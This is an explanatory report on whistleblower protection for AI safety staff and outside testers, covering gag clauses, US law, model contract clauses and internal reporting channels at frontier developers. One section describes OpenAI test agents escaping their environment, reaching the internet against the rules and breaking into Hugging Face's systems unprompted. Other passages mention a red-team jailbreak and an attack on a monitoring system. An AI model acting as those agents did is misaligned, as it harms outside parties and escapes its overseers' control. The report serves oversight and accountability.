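# Whistleblower protection for AI safety staff and outside red-teamers

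## Who sees the danger first and why they may stay silent

Whistleblower protection is the law, contract terms and company procedures that let people report danger or wrongdoing they have learned of at work without losing their livelihood. In the United States, nuclear workers have had a version since 1978, airline workers since 2000 and Wall Street workers since 2010, according to Luskin in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The subject is much newer in artificial intelligence, where it chiefly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies know things about their models that nobody else can find out, and they never release some of the models.

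A whistleblower is a person who reports such danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a board or a regulator. Retaliation is harm done to the whistleblower for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, lost shares or lost access to the models. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation.

Retaliation seems to be common. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew thirty cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dated 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their career prospects (the ranges reflect gaps in the records). All thirty are well-known cases in which the report had some effect, so the percentages are not a forecast for an AI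 company. Half of the thirty first reported to someone inside the organisation, but over 80% made their last report to someone outside it. This pattern is probably more reliable than the other figures, because an earlier study of whistleblowers found it too.

### What each group can see, and lose

Safety staff are the developer's own employees who test models, study their behaviour and build the systems that monitor them. They see the most because they can follow a model through training, read its logs and ask the colleague who ran an experiment what went wrong. They also have the most to lose, since much of their pay comes as shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit terms and so risked nearly $2 million in equity he had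 already earned. Staff who stay also run risks. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, a charge they dispute.

Contracted testers work for other organisations and examine a model under an agreement with the developer. Many are red-teamers, who probe a model for dangerous behaviour as an adversary would. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that its outside testers had included the American and British government AI safety institutes and the private groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tester receives a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and sends it questions through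 a remote interface. The tester does not see the developer's internal systems or, in some cases, the product that ships. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word.

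A developer cannot fire a contracted tester as it would an employee, but it has similar leverage because it can decline to send the next model. People who work at a testing group know that without early models they would have little to test.

Embedded assessors are contracted testers who work inside a developer's premises or systems but are employed by someone else. The practice began in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send people in: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo staff are to stay for four months, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

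These assessors see more than a remote tester does. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and read the raw reasoning text that models write as they work. Transluce adds that this is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo's assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried engineer who is not on the list therefore cannot discuss a concern with them privately. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that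 it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. For now the assessors depend on OpenAI's goodwill, since it approves each member of Transluce's team and rules on each request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Independent researchers test a released model with no agreement beyond its terms of service. They see what any customer sees, and they see it too late to prevent the release. They have signed no confidentiality agreement and owe the developer no favours, so in that respect they are the freest of these groups to speak. But the developer can close their accounts, and a researcher who broke the terms of service to show a danger may also have to worry about a lawsuit.

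### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed how much outsiders rely on people inside AI companies. OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' skill at cyberattacks when the models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without any human directing them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

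Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and found a day later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

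Koch and his co-authors criticize OpenAI for disclosing the incident only after Hugging Face had. These dates weaken that criticism, since OpenAI came forward a day after it made the connection. Their other example is more troubling. They write that OpenAI kept a separate incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July, it mentioned no earlier warning. Three days later, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, were publicly asking for basic details, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). The most important fact for whistleblowing came out on 26 August in OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team had watched an agent reach the internet against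 the rules and take part in an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They had the immediate damage repaired, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI describes a failure to pass news upward. It does not describe anyone who tried to raise the alarm and suffered for it, so the incident is poor evidence about retaliation but better evidence about who knows what. At OpenAI's invitation, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examined the affair. They spent six days on site, could not query the model involved, and were asked to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May warning. The public learned of that warning because OpenAI chose to publish it. If it had not, the only remaining source would have been someone on that team.

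### Danger without a broken law

Suppose a member of the team had gone to a government body in June. Sayidali and colleagues consider a very similar case, in which an employee sees the risk beforehand and reports it, and conclude that it is unclear whether American law would have protected that person. Most whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking, but no outside company had suffered a break-in by June, so the team member would have been reporting a danger.

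The United States has no single whistleblower statute. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Everyone else depends on provisions in more than fifty other federal statutes, by the count in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each covers a particular industry or kind of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, protects people who expose corporate fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that private employees generally have weaker protection than public ones, even though private companies build most of the models.

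Much of what would alarm a safety researcher falls outside these protections. For example, a company may cut short the tests that its own safety policy requires, which is not in itself a crime. Luskin cites the hurried testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni in 2024, which employees reported to the press. California has since passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, but it protects reports of danger only above a high threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

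One obvious fix is to protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do this for AI workers, using the same "substantial and specific" wording. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still a bill in August 2026. Supporters of the fix disagree about how well that wording fits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the concern that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely AI risks are and when they might arrive. Sayidali and colleagues are less concerned, because courts have not required a catastrophe to be looming before an employee may speak. That settles how severe the danger must be, but it is less help in deciding how sure the employee must be, which is usually the harder question with AI. This is why there is interest in a reasonable-belief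 standard, which protects a reporter who had good grounds for the concern even if it proves mistaken.

Outside testers also have less protection from retaliation, because the laws against it mostly restrain employers, and OpenAI does not employ the people Apollo or Transluce sends. If OpenAI stops inviting them, nobody has lost a job there, and it is hard to say what a court would order the company to undo.

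### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people had described the gap in the law two years before the Hugging Face incident. On 4 June 2024 they published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and most of the later debate starts from it. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, the other two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter's central complaint is that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and that whistleblower law was no help because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

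1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding money or shares a person has already earned. (OpenAI's exit terms had done both.)
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which those people may also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
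4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand would require the most of a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, concerns should go there first. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public. The letter doesn't settle who decides that a process is adequate or has failed, or how long an employee must wait to find out. The signatories were also requesting promises from companies, with no statute to back the request, and the letter covers only current and former employees, not contracted testers.

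### An invented case

In an invented case, a frontier developer plans to release a new model in ten days. A staff evaluator on its safety team tries twenty times to get seriously dangerous help from the model and succeeds six times. A contracted tester, who works for an outside organisation and accesses the model remotely, also succeeds in six of twenty attempts. Both report their findings. The managers read the reports and decide to release the model on schedule.

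The managers may have a point, because twenty attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, six successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54% for the true rate. But even the bottom of that range is about one attempt in eight. The managers might add that filters due to go on at launch will catch most of these requests, but neither the evaluator nor the tester has seen the filters work. The evaluator could perhaps ask a colleague to show them the filters, while the tester can only ask the developer.

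The evaluator and the tester both have confidentiality agreements. The evaluator also has a salary and shares, and the tester's employer hopes to receive the developer's next model. Neither person can name a law that the release would clearly break.

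## Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms

The evaluator in the invented case probably agreed to confidentiality terms long before finding anything. Technology companies normally include a confidentiality clause in employment contracts, and the papers an employee signs on leaving may add others.

A broad confidentiality clause covers everything an employee learns at work that the company has not published. That includes trade secrets, but also the fact that a team skipped a test. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, usually even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Some companies also tie shares to these terms, so that an employee who refuses to sign loses vested equity, meaning shares they have already earned. Others require employees to notify the company, or get its consent, before they speak to an authority, which tells managers who is about to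 report them. Forced arbitration matters later, if the employee is in a dispute with the company. It sends the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so the public may never hear the evidence. (The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban it for the claims the bill covers.)

A company rarely has to enforce these terms, because the fear of a lawsuit is usually enough to keep employees quiet. Employees who stay silent for this reason leave no record, so nobody can count the warnings that the terms have prevented.

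### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used several of these terms together for years. In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

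Under OpenAI's separation letter, employees with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to the Vox extract in Hasnain's reading log. The release contained a ban on criticizing the company.

The blogger Zvi (2024), in *OpenAI*, says outsiders took so long to find out about the terms because everyone signed and then could not talk about them. "Everyone" may be slightly too strong, since Cullen O'Keefe, a former employee, has said he is under no non-disparagement obligation. The terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, refused to sign. He put at risk nearly $2 million in equity, about 85% of his family's net worth.

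Sam Altman apologised within days. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained company documents both men had signed, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that Altman did know. His signature doesn't prove he had read the clause. Kwon's account is harder to accept, because the 60-day condition was stated plainly in a letter with his name at the bottom.

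OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat of taking them was enough to get people to sign.

On 23 May OpenAI reversed the policy. In a statement that Quartz quotes, it promised never to take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed, so Kokotajlo should keep his. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. The people who got these presumably had enough standing to negotiate their exits, and some of them may know a good deal about the company.

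For others, the release could be quite informal. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee with ties to METR recalls signing the agreement and assuming that OpenAI could not mean to sue people for saying true and reasonable things. Lawyers later advised that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and OpenAI sent an email saying it would release the former employee. The clause did not much frighten this person, but a more cautious colleague could have stayed silent for years because of it.

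### The complaint to the SEC

The reversal dealt with criticism and shares. It left open whether OpenAI's contracts had also stopped people from going to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers took that question to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, and their lawyers followed up with a letter to its chair on 1 July 2024. The letter became public on 13 July. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

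1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
4. Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

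Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) makes a stronger version of the first charge, reporting that the agreements prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about violations. The law firm's version is narrower, since a clause can fail to mention the SEC without explicitly prohibiting contact with it. An employee reading only the contract might not notice the difference.

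The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. Kohn (2024) said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that they also wanted an investigation of any misconduct that employees had not disclosed for fear of the agreements. These are the complainants' allegations and demands, not SEC findings.

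On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked for permission to give information to federal authorities. The last question is the most useful, although a count of zero could equally mean that nobody had anything to report or that nobody wanted to ask.

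### The request from Google DeepMind staff

A similar clause at Google DeepMind in London became public in late 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned that October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She then criticised Google publicly, although her contract banned her from doing so for life. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, quotes her as saying that "being sued by Google is different" from being fired over her activism, which she had always been prepared for.

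Her case led British colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found similar wording, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Many had agreed not to criticise the company as a condition of employment, before they knew of any problems there. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. Employees asked Google to remove it so that they could warn the public about AI risks.

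Google gave them part of what they wanted. It says that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and that it has changed the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that existing contracts remained unchanged as of 5 November. Google also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". One employee replied that if Google cannot enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

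The employees' argument is stronger. If Google never intends to enforce the clause, it would lose almost nothing by deleting it. The assurance also covers only people who have left, so it does not help a researcher who wants to speak and keep their job. A later executive might decide to enforce the clause, and although a court might hold Google to its assurance, an employee would have to be sued to find out.

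Liguori is not a typical AI safety whistleblower, because she objected to contracts that the press had already reported and did not reveal a hidden danger. The clause would still apply equally to a colleague who had found a dangerous flaw in a model. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest even if a contract forbids them, but far from all criticism.

### What American law forbids a company to write

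American law limits these terms in several places. Each limit applies to certain subjects, and most also specify who may receive the report.

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that anyone kept quiet. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations with outsiders without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of no instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting. The rule also covers privately held companies, as Whistleblower Network News notes, and OpenAI was one when the whistleblowers complained.

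But the rule covers only reports that concern securities law. Suppose the developer in the invented case had told investors that it never releases a model that fails certain tests, and this model had failed them. The evaluator could then report possible investor fraud to the SEC. If the developer had made no statement of that kind, a dangerous release would fall outside the SEC's authority, and the rule would not help the evaluator.

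The trade-secret immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects a person from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret solely to report or investigate any suspected violation of law. They must make the disclosure in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer. A person may also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal trade-secret suit. "Employee" here includes contractors and consultants, which may help some outside testers.

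The evaluator still has to suspect that someone broke a law. The list of recipients leaves out journalists, safety groups such as METR and, because the only officials it names are American, Britain's AI Security Institute. The immunity is from liability under trade-secret law, and the text does not mention claims for breach of contract. It also does not stop the company from firing the evaluator.

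The Labor Code of California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, forbids employers to adopt any rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. The state's SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to block protected reports of catastrophic danger. The law protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

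A different California law covers speech to the public. Since 2022, it has barred companies from using non-disparagement clauses to stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, with harassment and discrimination as its main examples. Employees may disclose these acts to anyone, including a newspaper. The law is somewhat wider than the columnist Parmy Olson suggests when she describes it as protecting people who speak out about harassment even after signing a non-disclosure agreement. It is doubtful, however, that releasing a model after worrying test results counts as an unlawful act in the workplace.

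So if the evaluator wants to show the results to METR or describe them to a reporter, but cannot identify a law that was broken, none of these provisions clearly overrides the contract. The evaluator would have to rely on what the developer had agreed to in writing.

### What a developer may fairly keep secret

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Details of a company's security would help someone steal the weights. Safety staff also handle hazardous information, such as prompts that got past a model's safeguards and the dangerous answers it gave. A well-meaning whistleblower who published any of this could cause the harm they were trying to prevent.

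Companies usually defend these terms as a way to protect sensitive business information. A Google spokesperson gave that reason when an employee sued the company over its confidentiality agreements in 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Reformers mostly accept it. The Right to Warn signatories agreed to protect trade secrets, and Senator Grassley said in remarks his office published that his bill was not about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality".

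These reasons support confidentiality for particular kinds of information, but not non-disparagement clauses, because a person can criticise a company harshly without revealing secrets. They also do little to justify keeping a description of the danger from a regulator, since a report seldom needs to include the weights or working prompts that an agency might fail to store securely.

It is harder to decide whether staff should be free to disclose test results. A statement such as "The model gave seriously dangerous help in six of twenty attempts" does not reveal the method, but an attacker could learn from it that the model is worth trying. That risk is small before release, when outsiders cannot reach the model, and greater after release until the developer fixes the problem. A reasonable compromise is to let staff disclose the result but require them to withhold the method.

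### A defective clause and a sound one

Both clauses below are invented for illustration. The first combines the faults described above.

> The Employee shall not, during or after employment, disclose any non-public information about the Company or make any statement that could harm its reputation, except as required by law. Before communicating with any government body about the Company, the Employee shall notify the Legal Department and obtain its written consent. The Employee waives any award for such a communication. If the Employee breaches this Agreement or reveals its existence, the Company may cancel the Employee's vested shares.

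- "During or after employment" has no end date, so the ban lasts for life.
- "Any non-public information" covers the evaluator's six successes as well as the weights.
- "Could harm its reputation" applies to true statements, and almost any safety warning could harm a company's reputation.
- "Except as required by law" looks like an exception for whistleblowers. It helps only people whom the law compels to speak, for example under a subpoena, and most whistleblowers come forward voluntarily.
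- "Notify the Legal Department and obtain its written consent" identifies the reporter and lets the company refuse. For reports to the SEC about securities violations, it conflicts with Rule 21F-17.
- "Waives any award" removes money that might make up for a lost career. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects.
- "Reveals its existence" prevents employees from comparing terms or asking for advice, and the threat to their shares makes them likely to obey.

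The second clause would sit in the same contract as an ordinary confidentiality term and limit it.

> (1) No agreement with the Company restricts the Employee from reporting to a government authority a suspected breach of law, or what the Employee reasonably believes is a serious risk to public safety. (2) The Employee need not notify the Company or obtain its consent, and may keep any award. (3) The Employee may make the same report in confidence to a lawyer or to [named independent body], including confidential information the recipient needs to assess it. (4) The Employee may criticise the Company publicly and disclose the nature and results of safety concerns, but shall not publish model weights, source code, training methods, security details, or information that would materially help someone cause serious harm. (5) The Company will not sue, dismiss or otherwise penalise the Employee,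 or withhold pay or vested shares, for anything this clause permits. (6) The Employee may take a dispute about this clause to a public court. (7) This clause overrides any conflicting term, including in earlier agreements, and continues after employment ends.

In (1), "any agreement" includes exit papers and share plans, where a company might otherwise put the restriction back. "Reasonably believes" sets the reasonable-belief standard, which would protect the evaluator even if the launch filters later turned out to work. "Serious risk to public safety" means the evaluator would not have to identify a broken law.

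Part (2) reverses the duty to notify and the waiver of awards. Part (3) goes beyond what American law requires by allowing a confidential report to an outside safety group. The contract should name the group, since a phrase like "an appropriate organisation" would not tell the employee which groups qualify. Under "needs to assess it", the employee can share the test logs but could rarely share the weights.

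Part (4) is the most likely to cause disputes. It lists what the employee may not publish and avoids the general term "trade secrets", which a company could stretch to cover an embarrassing test result. Deciding what would "materially help" still takes judgement, so a careful employee might ask the body named in (3) to review a statement before publishing it.

Part (5) addresses the threat used in OpenAI's exit papers. Part (6) keeps disputes out of private arbitration. The words "including in earlier agreements" in part (7) would extend to DeepMind's existing staff the change that Google has so far made only for new hires. An American developer should also print the notice of trade-secret immunity beside the clause, so that employees know about the immunity before they need it.

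## Building a reporting channel inside the company

A sound contract would leave the evaluator in the invented case free to report the concern, but someone must still receive the report and be able to act on it before the release. The evaluator's managers have already read the findings and kept the release date. An internal channel is a company's own procedure for taking a concern beyond those managers.

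Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published whistleblowing policies. The current version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) dates from January. Anthropic's policy is narrower and covers reports that the company has broken its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two nonprofits rate such policies: the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI workers who want to raise concerns.

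### What staff may report, and who may report it

A company first has to decide whether the channel accepts only reports of broken rules or also reports of danger. Broken rules are easier to investigate, but a channel limited to them would turn away an evaluator who believes a release is dangerous but cannot name a rule it breaks.

OpenAI accepts both kinds of report. It calls the first kind misconduct and the second an "AI safety concern", which is any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, such as gaps in red-teaming or weak safeguards. The evaluator's six successes would qualify as a safety concern. OpenAI investigates misconduct and sets deadlines for it, but does neither for safety concerns. It counts an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct, but lists non-compliance with its safety framework as a safety concern. An employee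 who suspects that managers skipped a required test therefore has to guess whether they did so intentionally, because that determines whether the report has a deadline.

Anthropic's channel covers only suspected breaches of its framework, which is why AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial. Anthropic keeps a separate, unpublished policy for breaches of law and of other company rules. The weakness of this design is that Anthropic can rewrite the framework, and once it drops a commitment, staff can no longer use the channel to report a breach of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises version 3.0 for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause.

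The company also has to decide who may use the channel. Former employees are worth including because they know a lot and can no longer lose their jobs. OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which probably includes a contracted tester, but it covers former staff only where European law requires it. Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members. The policy also seems to cover research partners and evaluation groups, though AIWI wanted to clarify to what extent.

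### Intake, triage and investigation

If an anonymous hotline works in only one direction, the investigator cannot ask the reporter questions. A two-way system lets the reporter read and answer messages without giving a name. OpenAI's Integrity Line works this way, and OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify the sender. Anthropic uses a platform from an outside supplier, NAVEX.

Anonymity matters because, according to AIWI, the employee had reported inside the company first in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC. That figure overstates the danger of internal reporting, since about three quarters of the SEC's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had also started inside, and a company cannot punish a whistleblower it does not know about. In the invented case, anonymity would give the evaluator little protection because the managers already have the same findings under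 the evaluator's name. The tester's matching result helps a little, as the report could have come from either of them.

The company then has to decide who sorts the reports, a step called triage. The main options are lawyers, compliance staff and technical experts. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for running the channel through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The January version of the policy puts the Compliance team in charge. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomes the change but finds it unclear how independent that team is of the lawyers, HR and the executives.

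Compliance staff are unlikely to know whether six successes in twenty tries is alarming, so they have to ask an expert, and the experts who know a model best usually work on it. A company can avoid this conflict of interest by agreeing in advance on reviewers from other projects or from outside. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its reporting function has its own AI experts and can hire outside ones without management's approval.

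The investigator should also be outside the reporter's management line, or the person who approved the release may review their own decision. For misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, although the investigator later takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". Safety concerns get no investigator. Instead, compliance and the experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance may close the matter if it finds the appropriate people were involved. The managers in the invented case had both reports, so they would probably pass this test unless the reviewer asked whether anyone had tried the attack with the launch filters on.

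Some reports will be about executives, who usually set the release date. These reports need a route to the board that no executive controls. According to AIWI, Anthropic sends reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer to the company's president. This bypasses the officer but keeps the matter among executives. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether to pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but its published policy lists neither as a contact.

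### Deadlines and the power to delay a release

Without deadlines, a company can simply wait until the reporter gives up. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. For a safety concern it promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over. Google DeepMind described the strictest timetable to the Future of Life Institute: acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to go to the board or a regulator if the company misses a date. Nobody outside can check this against the policy, because Google has not published it. (European law sets a limit of three months for feedback, so 90 days is not unusually slow.)

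None of these deadlines is tied to the release date. To link them, the company has to give the channel the power to delay a release and choose who holds that power. Some employees would stop a launch for poor reasons if everyone could, but giving the power only to the chief executive would add nothing to the decision the company has already made.

OpenAI's reporting policy contains no such power, and AIWI describes none in Anthropic's. Without it, the body that receives a report can only offer advice. It is unclear whether other bodies in the companies have this power. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders may override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risky models. The institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment over executives' objections, and its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power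 over deployment.

A short automatic hold might be a reasonable compromise. A technical reviewer from outside the product team would read the report and, if it is credible and the possible harm is severe, hold the release for up to five working days. Only a board committee could lift the hold early or extend it. A false alarm would then delay the release by a week at most.

### Feedback, appeal and records

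Someone who reports a problem and hears nothing back will reasonably assume that nothing happened, and may go to the press even though the company has fixed it. The company should therefore explain what it did and why, leaving out personnel matters. The evaluator, for example, needs to see the results of any test of the filters, because a notice that the review has ended would not show whether the danger remains.

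A reporter who disagrees with the company's answer should be able to appeal to a board committee. The committee should receive the original report, because summaries tend to lose alarming details as they pass through layers of management. AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy and no way for a dissatisfied reporter to reach the board's safety committee directly.

The company should also keep a dated record of the report, the evidence, the decision and who made it. With a searchable record, OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the May warning before the Hugging Face attack. But a record that names the reporter makes retaliation easier, so the company should keep the reporter's name in a separate file that few people can open. The reporter may also be unable to obtain the record later. AIWI points out that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of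 a report.

### The two published policies compared

The table's entries for Anthropic combine AIWI's description of the December 2025 version with the Future of Life Institute's scoring of the March 2026 version. Anthropic says the update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

| Step | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
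| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors, other service providers; former staff where EU law requires | Employees and board members; apparently research partners and evaluation groups |
| Anonymous two-way intake | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through NAVEX |
| Triage | Compliance, with subject experts | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Independent investigator | Misconduct: yes, after a conflict check. Safety: no formal investigation | Full marks for investigators' independence and resources, half marks for the impartiality of the person who receives reports |
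| Route around executives | Board committee, if Compliance decides to escalate | Company president, for reports about the officer |
| Deadlines | Misconduct: 2 business days, then 30 days. Safety: none | None credited |
| Power to delay a release | None | None described |
| Feedback | Misconduct: the outcome, within privacy limits. Safety: notice that the review has ended | No dated commitment credited |
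| Appeal | None | None credited |
| Records | Compliance tracks each concern; no retention period | No retention period credited; a promise of monitoring and reviews |

OpenAI's policy is broader, so the evaluator could more easily get a concern accepted there. At Anthropic, the evaluator would have to argue that the release breaks the framework, but if that argument succeeded, the concern would be harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion. Neither policy sets a deadline for deciding on a safety report.

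### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

None of these four companies had published a full whistleblowing policy by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google has a public code of conduct that lists reporting contacts and forbids retaliation. It told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since its 2025 answers.

Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal and summarises it in its code of conduct. It is also writing a procedure for reports of catastrophic danger and of breaches of its AI safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously. But every report will eventually go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so the procedure is poorly designed for complaints about the Chief AI Officer.

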